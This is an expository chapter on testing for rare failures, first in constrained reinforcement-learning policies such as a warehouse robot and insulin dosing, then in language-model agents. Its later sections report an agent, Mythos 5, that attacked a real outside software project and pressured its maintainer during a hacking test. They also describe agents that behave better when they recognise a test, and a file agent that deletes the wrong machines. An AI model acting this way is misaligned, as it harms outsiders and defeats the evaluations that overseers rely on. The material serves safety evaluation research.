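The list of cells used to calculate the percentage is often more useful than the percentage itself. A tester can see from the list that nobody has tried the ramp, which an average cost from the same episodes would not reveal. A customer with a different building can also compare the list with that building's floors, loads and layouts, and ask for any missing ones to be tested before the robot arrives.

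## How deployment changes which states are visited

Suppose the warehouse robot passes its tests and is then deployed in a building with the same layout but a wetter climate. The robot enters the ramp when rain coincides with a blocked aisle, which happened in 1 of 100,000 test episodes but happens in 1 of 100 here. This raises the average cost from 0.0504 to 0.45, more than four times the limit of 0.1, even though the policy is unchanged. The earlier figure was correct for the test conditions, and the mistake was to assume that deployment would resemble them. A much smaller change would also have put the robot over its limit, since that happens once it enters the ramp in more than 1 of 800 episodes.

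### What can change while the policy stays the same

A *trajectory* τ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability is a product:

$$P(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here μ gives the probability of each starting state, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ from state s after action a, and H is the number of steps. Deployment can change μ, P and H even though the policy π stays the same.

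Deployment can bring **new starting states**. The rain is an example if it has already started and the aisle is already blocked when the episode begins. A worker can also create one by steering the robot into an unfamiliar corner and then handing control back.

New dynamics change the transition probabilities P. For example, a robot with worn tyres stops a little later than it did in the test, so it sees a slightly different scene and may choose a different action. These differences can add up over an episode until the robot reaches a state it never visited in testing.

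Episodes can also be longer in deployment than in testing, and some states occur only late in an episode. If every test ends after 200 steps and the battery runs low after 1,000, no test episode contains a robot with a low battery. A tester could easily correct for the extra length if the chance of an accident were the same at every step, because an episode ten times as long would then have about ten times the chance of one.

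The hardest change to anticipate is other agents adapting to the policy. During the test, workers may keep well away from the robot. After a few weeks they learn that it always stops for people, and some begin to walk straight in front of it. Their behaviour is part of P, but it changes in response to the policy, so a tester cannot record it before the policy is in use.

Running the same policy more often increases the number of accidents without making each episode less safe. If the fleet that completes 10,000 episodes a day doubles in size, it has a severe accident about every 6 days instead of every 12. Rain raises the accident rate per episode from 8 in a million to 8 in a thousand, so the original fleet has 80 accidents a day. A tester who worries about fleet size needs more episodes under the same conditions, but no number of those episodes will reveal the effect of rain. In practice,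 the effects of a larger fleet and changed conditions can be hard to separate, because twice as many robots in one building will also block each other's aisles.

### Two bounds on the new failure rate

If the tester knows something about how far deployment differs from the test, it is possible to limit how much worse the failure rate can get. Suppose that no trajectory becomes more than k times likelier. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that end in failure, so

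$$p_{\text{deploy}}=\sum_{\tau\in F}P_{\text{deploy}}(\tau)\;\le\;k\sum_{\tau\in F}P_{\text{test}}(\tau)=k\,p_{\text{test}}$$

where F is the set of failing trajectories. In the wet building, trajectories with rain and a blocked aisle become 1,000 times likelier. The bound is 1,000 times 8 in a million, or 8 in 1,000, which is the robot's actual new accident rate. (A similar bound holds for visits to states, with the visitation ratio used to measure coverage in place of k.)

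The policy's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so k depends only on the starting states and the environment. But the ratios for each step multiply, as importance weights do. If each transition becomes at most 1.01 times as likely, k can reach about 7 over 200 steps. If deployment allows a transition that was impossible in the test, k is infinite for any trajectory containing it.

Another bound copes with new transitions. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Suppose that for every state and action, the transition probabilities in deployment differ from those in the test by at most e in total variation. Now imagine running a test episode and a deployment episode side by side:

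1. Both begin in the same state, and the policy chooses the same action in both.
2. By the definition of total variation, one can draw the two next states jointly so that they differ with probability at most e.
3. As long as they agree, the same argument applies to the next step.
4. Over H steps, the chance that the two episodes ever separate is therefore at most He.

If they never separate, they both fail or both succeed. The failure probabilities can therefore differ by no more than the chance of separation:

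$$p_{\text{deploy}}\le p_{\text{test}}+He$$

If the distribution of starting states also changes, the right-hand side of the bound includes the total variation distance between the old and new starting distributions. In the wet building that distance is about 0.01, so the bound allows an increase of about 0.01. The actual increase is 0.008.

The bound is far less useful for a small change at every step. With H = 200 and e = 0.0001, He is 0.02. If the robot's tested failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the bound allows the failure rate to rise by up to 0.02, which is 2,000 times the tested rate. If an episode can cost at most 50, the bound allows the average cost to rise by up to 1, which is ten times the limit.

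No derivation can remove most of this allowance without further assumptions. Suppose the test floor never caused a brake fault, but the customer's floor causes one in 1 of every 10,000 steps, and each fault leads to an accident. Over 200 steps the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or 1.98%, which is almost exactly what the bound allows.

To bring the allowance down to 1 in 100,000, e would have to be at most 5 in 100 million. By the rule of three, ruling out a new fault at that rate takes about 60 million steps in the customer's building without seeing one. That is 300,000 episodes, as many as the tester would need to check a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 there directly. Comparing the two environments therefore saves little testing unless someone has a physical reason to believe they are nearly identical, such as the same flooring from the same supplier.

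### Histories that the data hardly cover

Many tests run in a simulator learned from recorded data. The recordings may come from human drivers or an older policy, which behave differently from the policy under test. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, derives a bound for this case that works even if the largest ratio is infinite.

A *history* is everything that has happened in the episode so far. Suwandi treats a history and the next action as poorly covered if the new policy produces them more than c times as often as the policy behind the recordings. Write δ(c) for the probability that an episode reaches any poorly covered history, and η for the simulator's average prediction error per recorded episode, in bits (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For any kind of failure,

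$$\left|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{simulator}}\right|\le\delta(c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

The proof switches from the real environment to the simulator as soon as an episode reaches a poorly covered history. Before the switch, the simulator's error is at most c times its error on the recordings, which leads to the square root in the bound. After the switch, the error could be any size, but the switch occurs with probability at most δ(c). An episode that spends 100 steps in poorly covered histories therefore adds no more to the bound than one that spends a single step there.

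The tester can choose any c of at least 1. Suppose that human drivers took the ramp in 1 of 100,000 recorded episodes, that the policy takes it in 1 of 100 under the same weather, and that every other history is at most 10 times as common under the policy as in the recordings. Let η be 0.00001 bits. With c = 10, the ramp is poorly covered, and the bound is 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.016. With c = 1,000, nothing is poorly covered, so the bound is just the square-root term, 0.059. Choosing c = 10 therefore gives the tighter bound, even though it leaves the ramp out of the simulator's guarantee. Both bounds are much too loose to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

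Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped. A simulator can match its recordings perfectly and still be wrong about an action that never appears in them. If the policy takes that action with probability q, the error in the result can be exactly q.

If a simulator's average error on the recordings is η, and a history appears in them with probability h, the simulator's error from that history onward can be as large as η/h. For the ramp, h is 1 in 100,000, so an average error of only 0.00001 bits allows an error of up to one bit. The simulator could then produce accidents on only 25% of ramp visits when the true figure is 80%.

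Rare buildings can make this worse when the simulator is trained on a mixture of environments, a case Suwandi also considers. If the customer's type of building made up 1 in 1,000 of the mixture, and the policy takes a route 100 times as often as the recorded drivers did, the error can be 100,000 times the average. The two factors multiply when the robot's history already shows which type of building it is in. If all the buildings look the same up to that point, only the factor of 100 matters. Suwandi does not claim that a tester can estimate these quantities from just any dataset, so the bound is more useful as a guide to what recordings to collect than as a certificate.

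### Eight algorithms and unseen patients

The diabetes experiment by Kwon and colleagues is the most thorough study in this area to measure what happens to constrained policies, whereas the bounds concern what could happen. Its environment is a simulated patient. Every five minutes, the policy recommends an insulin dose and a meal, either of which can be zero. The policy observes blood glucose, recent insulin and recent food, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or how quickly the patient absorbs food.

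The researchers used 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) and three settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. For each age group in each setting, they trained a policy on one patient and tested it on the other nine, repeating this with eight safe-learning algorithms and three random seeds. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test runs seven. They also simulated the training patients for seven days, so the longer episodes do not explain the difference between training and test patients.

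They judged the policies by clinical measures instead of the constraint cost used in training. *Time in range* is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The *risk index* rises as glucose moves further above or below safe levels. A safe policy was supposed to have a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range: training patients | Time in range: unseen patients | Risk index: training patients | Risk index: unseen patients |
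|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on their training patients but neither target on unseen ones. With Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), unseen patients' glucose was outside the safe range for about two and a half more hours a day than training patients' was. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, which projects each update back towards the constraint, controlled glucose so badly on its training patients that its results changed little on new ones. Kwon and colleagues attribute the poor control to a failure in training, so the small change is not evidence that PCPO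 generalises well.

The study is strong evidence that meeting a constraint in one environment does not ensure safety in a similar one. It is weaker evidence about rare states, because it measures overall degradation and does not count visits to states that were rare with the training patient. A new patient may have pushed the policies into unfamiliar combinations of glucose and insulin, or may have reacted differently in familiar ones. A policy that leaves glucose out of range almost a quarter of the time also fails often enough that a few tests on new patients would reveal the problem. Training on a single patient is another severe limitation. The researchers chose it to represent a shortage of patient data, but a developer with more data would train on many patients.

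### Training for varied or worst-case conditions

*Domain randomisation* is the usual way to train for many conditions at once. The developer draws friction, mass and other environment parameters at random and trains one policy across all the resulting conditions. For a constrained policy, this normally means keeping the average cost over all conditions within the limit. That average can hide a bad condition, just as an average over episodes hides a bad state. If a robot's cost per episode is 0.04 in nine buildings and 0.5 in a tenth, the average is 0.086, so the policy meets a limit of 0.1 even though its cost in the tenth building is five times that limit.

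In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues give a second reason why such training can underestimate the real cost. They bound the real cost by the cost in simulation plus a term for the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics, weighted by how often the policy visits each state in simulation. A policy can therefore meet its cost limit in every simulator and still exceed it in reality. To make training more pessimistic, they have several simulators with different parameters predict the next state at each step, and add a penalty to the constraint cost in proportion to how much the predictions differ. The policy then learns to avoid states where the simulators are unreliable.

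On a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the real machines. The pessimistic policies kept to the limit on both. They lost little performance on the four-legged robot and performed better on the car, where more cautious driving avoided overshooting the target. In six further simulated tasks, with different dynamics for training and testing, the policies from ordinary domain randomisation broke the limit every time and the pessimistic ones never did.

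This is good evidence about average cost, but the real-world tests had only five trials for the car and ten for the four-legged robot. Even ten trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. The penalty also depends on how much the simulators disagree. If none of them includes water, they will all make the same wrong prediction about the ramp, and the penalty there will be close to zero.

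A *robust constraint* replaces the average over conditions with the worst case:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_C(\pi;P)\le d$$

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the *uncertainty set* 𝒫 as the transition probabilities that the designer considers plausible. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) requires each constraint to hold under its own worst case when there are several. This would protect the tenth customer, because a policy fails if its constraint cost is 0.5 in even one building that 𝒫 covers.

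Policies that must satisfy robust constraints are much harder to compute. In an ordinary CMDP, a Lagrangian penalty with the right weight gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem, a property called strong duality. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) points out that strong duality fails for robust constraints. To get within ε of the best policy, standard methods for ordinary CMDPs need on the order of 1/ε² samples, while earlier methods for the robust problem need at least 1/ε⁸. At these rates, halving the error takes 256 times as many samples in the robust problem, compared with 4 times as many in the ordinary one.

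The protection also covers only the conditions in the uncertainty set. The policy is trained to handle a wetter climate only if the designer thought to include one, and a designer who didn't would get no warning. A robust constraint also still limits an average over episodes within each condition. If the robot enters the ramp in 1 of 100,000 episodes under every condition in the set, the constraint has no more effect on its driving there than a non-robust constraint would.

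### Blocking unsafe actions at runtime

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *shield* as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. It also describes *recovery policies*, which take over when the main policy is likely to enter an unsafe state. During deployment, a shield checks each action in the robot's current state, so it can help on the ramp even if the robot goes there once in a million episodes. But the shield has to predict the action's effect, and that prediction may be poor in a rare state.

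Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by giving the shield a range for each transition probability instead of a single estimate. The robot's starting budget is the highest probability of a violation that the designer will accept. The shield permits only choices that stay within the remaining budget on average, even under the worst probabilities in the range. For example, if the budget is 1% and an action leads half the time to a state where the risk is at least 3%, the action needs a budget of at least 1.5%, so the shield prevents the policy from choosing it every time.

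They prove that every policy the shield permits is safe, and that it permits every policy that is safe throughout the range. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates sometimes let the agent exceed the allowed risk. Scarce data on the ramp widens the ranges there and makes the shield more restrictive, which is the right response to a rare state. The guarantee holds with high confidence for the environment that produced the data, but it no longer applies if the floor becomes more slippery than the range allows.

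A designer can assume the worst of other agents that adapt. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield for a grid world in which an opponent tries to catch the agent. The shield allows for any move the opponent could make, so it does not matter what the opponent learns. Without a shield, the agent never learned to escape reliably and kept getting caught throughout training. A warehouse robot would hardly move if its shield had to allow for any worker jumping in front of it at any moment. To get a useful robot, the designer has to assume that workers will not do certain things, but they may later start doing them.

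A shield also changes which states the policy visits, and the change can be harmful. In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues first tried a shield with fixed rules, modelled on those in commercial insulin pumps. It gave sugar when glucose was low, withheld insulin when glucose was falling towards a low level, and forced an insulin dose when glucose was very high. The corrections overshot, so each one made another necessary. In type 1 patients treated by PPO-Lag, low-glucose events fell from 13.3% to 3.5%, but high-glucose events rose from 2.0% to 14.2%, and the risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4.

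The second shield used a learned model that adapts to each patient. It predicted the glucose level for every combination of the policy's most likely insulin doses and the possible meal sizes, and penalised combinations whose predicted glucose came too close to a dangerous level. With this shield, CPO's time in range for type 2 patients with a pump rose by 13.5 percentage points to 95.1%, and PPO-Lag's rose by 14.2 points to 93.0%. For type 1 patients, six of the algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points and the other two gained nothing. For type 2 patients without a pump, gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, and glucose became more variable with three algorithms.

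So the shield recovered much of what the new patients had cost, and for some groups more than that. It has several weaknesses as a protection against rare states:

- It chooses among the policy's own proposals, so it could not rescue PCPO.
- It only makes risky actions less likely and does not forbid them.
- The predictive check switches off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors had caused repeated overcorrection. In that band, which includes the start of dangerously low glucose, the decision is back with the policy.
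- The safety theorem assumes that the model rarely overestimates future glucose by more than a fixed margin. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

The predictive shield also made the evaluation 30 to 40 times slower. That may be acceptable for a system that makes a decision every five minutes, but not for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

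*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster shield for simulated robots. The shield infers friction, mass and gravity from the robot's latest movements and widens its safety margin when its recent predictions have been wrong. The policies were trained with these values scaled by factors between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested with more obstacles and factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5. Combined with a training method that discourages costly actions, the shield gave a better balance of reward and safety than six other algorithms and added between 5% and 45% to the running time. Its guarantee depends on accurate prediction margins and on a safe action being available. When no candidate action looks safe, the shield picks the least bad one. Even when both conditions hold, the setting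 used in the experiments allows a violation in 2% of steps, or 20 in an episode of 1,000.

Some shields keep learning after deployment, which creates a further shift. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first update came after 1,000 episodes and usually produced a very different shield. The agent then effectively faced a new environment, and its reward recovered only as its policy adapted. A deployed policy that no longer learns can't adapt this way, so a tester should test it again with each new version of the shield.

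### Watching for the shift

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues warn that a shield can create false confidence and recommend reporting how often it intervenes. A sudden rise in interventions suggests the robot is meeting conditions that were rare in the test. An operator can also count visits to known dangerous states and compare the count with the test's. At 10,000 episodes a day in the test climate, the fleet would enter the ramp about once every ten days. It exceeds its cost limit at more than 12 entries a day, so the operator can use that rate as the threshold for stopping the robots.

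In the wetter building, the fleet enters the ramp about 100 times a day and crosses that threshold within hours. By then, about ten robots have had a severe accident. A single robot with 20 episodes a day first enters the ramp after about five days on average, and that entry has an 80% chance of ending in an accident. Counting ramp entries is therefore a poor way to protect an individual robot or people on the ramp.

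It is better to monitor the conditions that lead robots onto the wet ramp. Rain and blocked aisles are each much more common than the two together, so the operator can notice within days that both happen more often than in the test, possibly before any robot has reached the ramp. The operator can then close the ramp in wet weather. This delays some deliveries but requires no new policy and no prediction of how the robot would behave on the ramp. It works only for dangers that someone has already identified. For other dangers, the operator can track how often robots enter cells that no test episode reached, and investigate when this becomes more frequent.

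## Rare failures in language-model agents

The company that owns the warehouse robots also uses a language-model agent to free up space on its servers. The agent can list, read, move and delete files, and its developer wants it never to delete customers' data without permission. Like the robot, the agent follows a policy, and tests can miss its rare failures for the same reason. But a tester can't list the agent's possible situations the way they could list the zones of a warehouse, and the agent may act differently when it gets the same request twice.

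### The transcript as the state

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An agent also writes *tool calls*, such as a command to delete a file. The software runs the command and adds the result to the *transcript*, which contains the instructions, the model's text and all earlier results. The next token can depend on anything in the transcript, so the transcript is part of the state. The rest of the state is the contents of the server, which the agent observes only through tool results.

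Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences. An agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer, so the agent visits almost every state only once. If a tester labels each of 10,000 episodes by its full transcript, every label will probably occur exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next label is new will be 100%. This estimate is correct, but it doesn't show how likely a harmful transcript is, because harmless transcripts are just as new as harmful ones.

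The tester has to group transcripts by features that might matter. Four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the folder contains customer data and whether an earlier command failed, give 16 groups, and 10,000 episodes can probably fill most of them. But if the agent deletes the wrong folder only when two folder names differ by a single character, each group may cover many safe situations and a few dangerous ones. Having transcripts in all 16 groups would then be no evidence that anyone had tested the dangerous case.

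### Constraint or trained tendency?

The rule "Never delete customers' data" works as a constraint cost if software can check every step for unauthorised deletions and record a cost of 1 for each. The check requires a log of deletions, a list of customers' files, and a record of what the user permitted. The developer also has to train or select the agent so that the expected total cost stays within a limit.

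Developers often write the rule into the agent's instructions instead, or train the model on rated examples of careful behaviour. This makes deletions less likely, but it is only a trained tendency, with no set limit on how often they may happen. A tester can still define a cost afterwards and measure it, but must then decide what average is acceptable.

It is hard to write a cost function that captures what a user has permitted. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete three old virtual machines, and the agent cannot find them and deletes three others with similar names. A function that tests only whether the agent may delete machines would record no cost, and the average cost would stay at zero however often this happened.

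An access control that blocks the deletion of customer files works like the robot's shield and does not depend on the model's tendencies. It has to cover every way of destroying the data, including overwriting a file with an empty one.

### Unusual inputs and unlucky samples

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because the model seldom draws the tokens that lead to it. Write D(x) for how often input x occurs and μ(x) for the probability that the model fails on x across its random draws. Then

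$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_x D(x)\,\mu(x)$$

Two agents can have the same failure rate for opposite reasons:

| | Agent with unusual inputs | Agent with unlucky samples |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that can cause a failure | 1 in 100,000 | all |
| Chance of failure on such an input | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that 10,000 ordinary tests show a failure | about 10% | about 10% |
| Failures if the tester repeats a failed request 100 times | 100 | probably none |

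For the first agent, the tester should search for unusual requests. This wouldn't help with the second, because every request is equally likely to lead to a failure. Tool results don't fit neatly into either case, because they vary by chance but reach the model as input. A server that times out once in 10,000 commands may lead to a failure that no wording of the request would cause.

Wu and Hilton developed an early method for unusual inputs in 2024. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how often a particular token is the model's most probable next token when inputs are random. The input determines the output, so all the rarity comes from the inputs. Wu and Hilton used importance sampling, with a search that found inputs likely to produce the token.

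Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, apply the same idea to models that hardly ever get a school maths problem wrong. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000.) They turned problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each, and found that a few values caused most of the failures. One template describes a drink made from sugar and water in a given ratio. When the ratio specified 1 cup of water, one model tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason, and this value accounted for 86% of its failures.

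The study used the cross-entropy method to learn which values to test more often, and mixed in ordinary tests to keep the weights bounded. In the best case, ordinary testing would have needed 156 times as many model runs for the same precision. Two models with over 99.9% accuracy failed on 0.025% and 0.061% of the versions of one template, a difference that a normal benchmark would not reveal.

Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority of several answers to the same problem was wrong, which removes most failures caused by unlucky sampling. For one model and template, raising the number of answers from 4 to 16 increased the saving from 3.7 times to 16.4 times, as expected if the remaining failures depend on the input. But the failure rates they measured were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 that five nines allows, and they left out cases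 with too few failures to estimate. A file agent's requests also don't come from a template with a known list of values.

### Estimating rare outputs from one input

Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random draws lead to a given event. Their method, *iterative unalignment*, uses an altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution:

1. Copy the model and generate a batch of outputs from the copy.
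2. Adjust the copy's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model.
3. Repeat for several hundred rounds, strengthening the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.
4. Generate new outputs from the finished copy and weight each one in which the event occurs.

As with a disturbance at every step, the weight is a product of ratios, here the original model's probability for each token divided by the copy's. The precision of the estimate μ̂ from N outputs depends on two properties of the copy:

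$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here μ is the event's true probability, r is how often the copy produces the event, and χ² measures how much the copy favours some ways of producing the event over others. If r were one half and χ² were zero, 100 outputs would give a standard error of 10% of μ. For an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to reach the same precision.

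The event hardly ever occurs in the first batches, so step 2 needs another signal. The developer supplies a *surrogate*, a quantity that the software can compute for any output and that rises as the output gets closer to the event. In most of the experiments, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in the output, and the surrogate was that token's average log-probability.

One can also work out the true rate of such events. At each step the model assigns the token a probability, whether or not the software draws it. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of this rate from every ordinary output. For the rarest events, this method determined the true rate to within about 1%.

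The experiments covered more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used to train the copy. The estimates are still rough. For events this rare on GPT-2, with 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate on average. This precision is enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100 million from 1 in 10,000, but not from 1 in 20 million.

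### From tokens to deleted data

The longest outputs in these experiments had 50 tokens, but an agent may write tens of thousands before it deletes anything. Small differences per token compound, just as differences per step do in a long episode. A 1% difference per token, always in the same direction, changes the weight by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000.

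The surrogate is also harder to design. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the copy for the delete command alone, since the event cannot happen without it. This works if the surrogate covers every important route to the harm. If the file agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, the copy may never learn that route. The estimate would then be too low even though the weights looked stable, as happened with the robot's shortcut through the loading dock. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights cannot prove that nothing is missing.

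The result would also be hard to check. Software can detect a token with certainty, but a person or another model has to judge whether a deletion did harm. There is also no independent figure for the true rate. The tester needs the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have, and a sealed environment for running a copy trained to cause damage.

Work on actual harmful text has so far dealt with much more common events. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Angell and colleagues that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method requires examples of the harm to start from.

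### Forecasts for large deployments

An estimate for one request doesn't give the risk over a million different ones. Jones and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by extrapolating *elicitation probabilities*, the chances that particular requests bring out a behaviour, from small tests to larger deployments. According to a summary by Yang and colleagues, the work used keywords in the output as a proxy for harmful information.

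Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test requests has a 1 in a million chance of making the file agent delete customer data, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million requests will have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The tester can make this forecast without seeing any deletions, provided they have a way to measure such small probabilities. But the forecast assumes that the million requests are of the same kinds as the 10,000. A new customer with differently named folders could break the trend.

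### Replaying saved transcripts

A tester can do the equivalent of placing the robot on the ramp by giving the agent a saved transcript up to some point and letting it continue. The tester can estimate a failure rate if the transcripts are a random sample from real use, but only the cost-to-go from that point if they were chosen because they are dangerous.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested new OpenAI models on random samples of ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They cut each conversation after a randomly selected user message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then checked real conversations after release. Over several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior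 before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

In just 11 of 20 categories, the replays gave a better forecast for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

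They traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So conversations with the old model were a fairly good substitute for conversations with the new one, at least for a single reply. An agent that acts for hundreds of steps has more chances to reach states its predecessor never reached.

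For agents, the tester also has to reproduce the tools. OpenAI used another model to simulate the tool results, with access to the original files and records of earlier tool calls. A classifier used to distinguish these replays from real episodes did hardly better than chance.

Random replays can miss rare failures, just as ordinary tests can. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate they can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

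### What the AISI replays showed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, replayed a transcript chosen because of a serious failure. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked people outside a test of AI agents' hacking skills in July 2026. The agent had open internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

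Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the point just before the agent submitted the code. They condensed the transcript into a summary, as agents routinely do when a transcript gets too long, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. The model then continued with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

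Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers asked it directly, its answers usually described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. When a further section explicitly ruled out attacking, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although the size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. Asking an agent what would be wrong is therefore no substitute for running it.

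Researchers can also change one part of the summary at a time to study what influences the behaviour, which they could not do with the original incident alone. All 25 runs led to an attack, so the chance of continuing from that summary is at least 89%, with 95% confidence. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic's replays from one point led to the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

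These figures don't give the probability of reaching that point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 original Mythos 5 runs, but most were less serious. If only one run in 43 reached a comparable situation, the 95% interval for its frequency would be 0.06% to 12%. This range would apply only to hacking tests with safeguards off, and a customer who uses the model to tidy files might never create such a situation. AISI's summaries were also edited, so the model might not have produced them itself.

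To see whether the failure was confined to one transcript, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and two models in none. The behaviour is evidently not limited to the original episode. But every exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, so the 60% rate is another result from selected starting states. Opus 5.5, one of the two models that never attempted an attack, had 300 runs, so by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as 1% even in these exercises.

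### Agents that recognise a test

A robot's controller seldom has any way to represent the idea of a test, but a language model can write in its reasoning that it is probably in one. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the test underestimates the failure rate. This is a form of deployment shift, because the test transcripts contain clues that real ones lack. Suppose the agent recognises a share a of the dangerous test episodes and always behaves well in those. If its failure rate is otherwise p, the tester observes

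$$p_{\text{test}}=(1-a)\,p$$

When a is 90%, the real rate is ten times the observed rate, and when it reaches 100%, the tester sees no failures, whatever the value of p.

The newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that better recognition of tests explains some or all of the improvement.

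A model may also behave worse when its reasoning treats its surroundings as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% failure rate may overstate how often it would fail with real tools. But discarding such failures would be a mistake, because in the original incident Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and went ahead with the attack. AISI's researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

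Replaying real conversations makes tests harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of the episodes in some traditional benchmarks. But these rates are averages over mostly ordinary conversations. Suppose ten of a million replays offer an opportunity for serious harm. If the model recognises all ten as tests and therefore behaves safely, the tester would see no serious failures, and the overall recognition rate would rise by no more than 0.001 percentage points.
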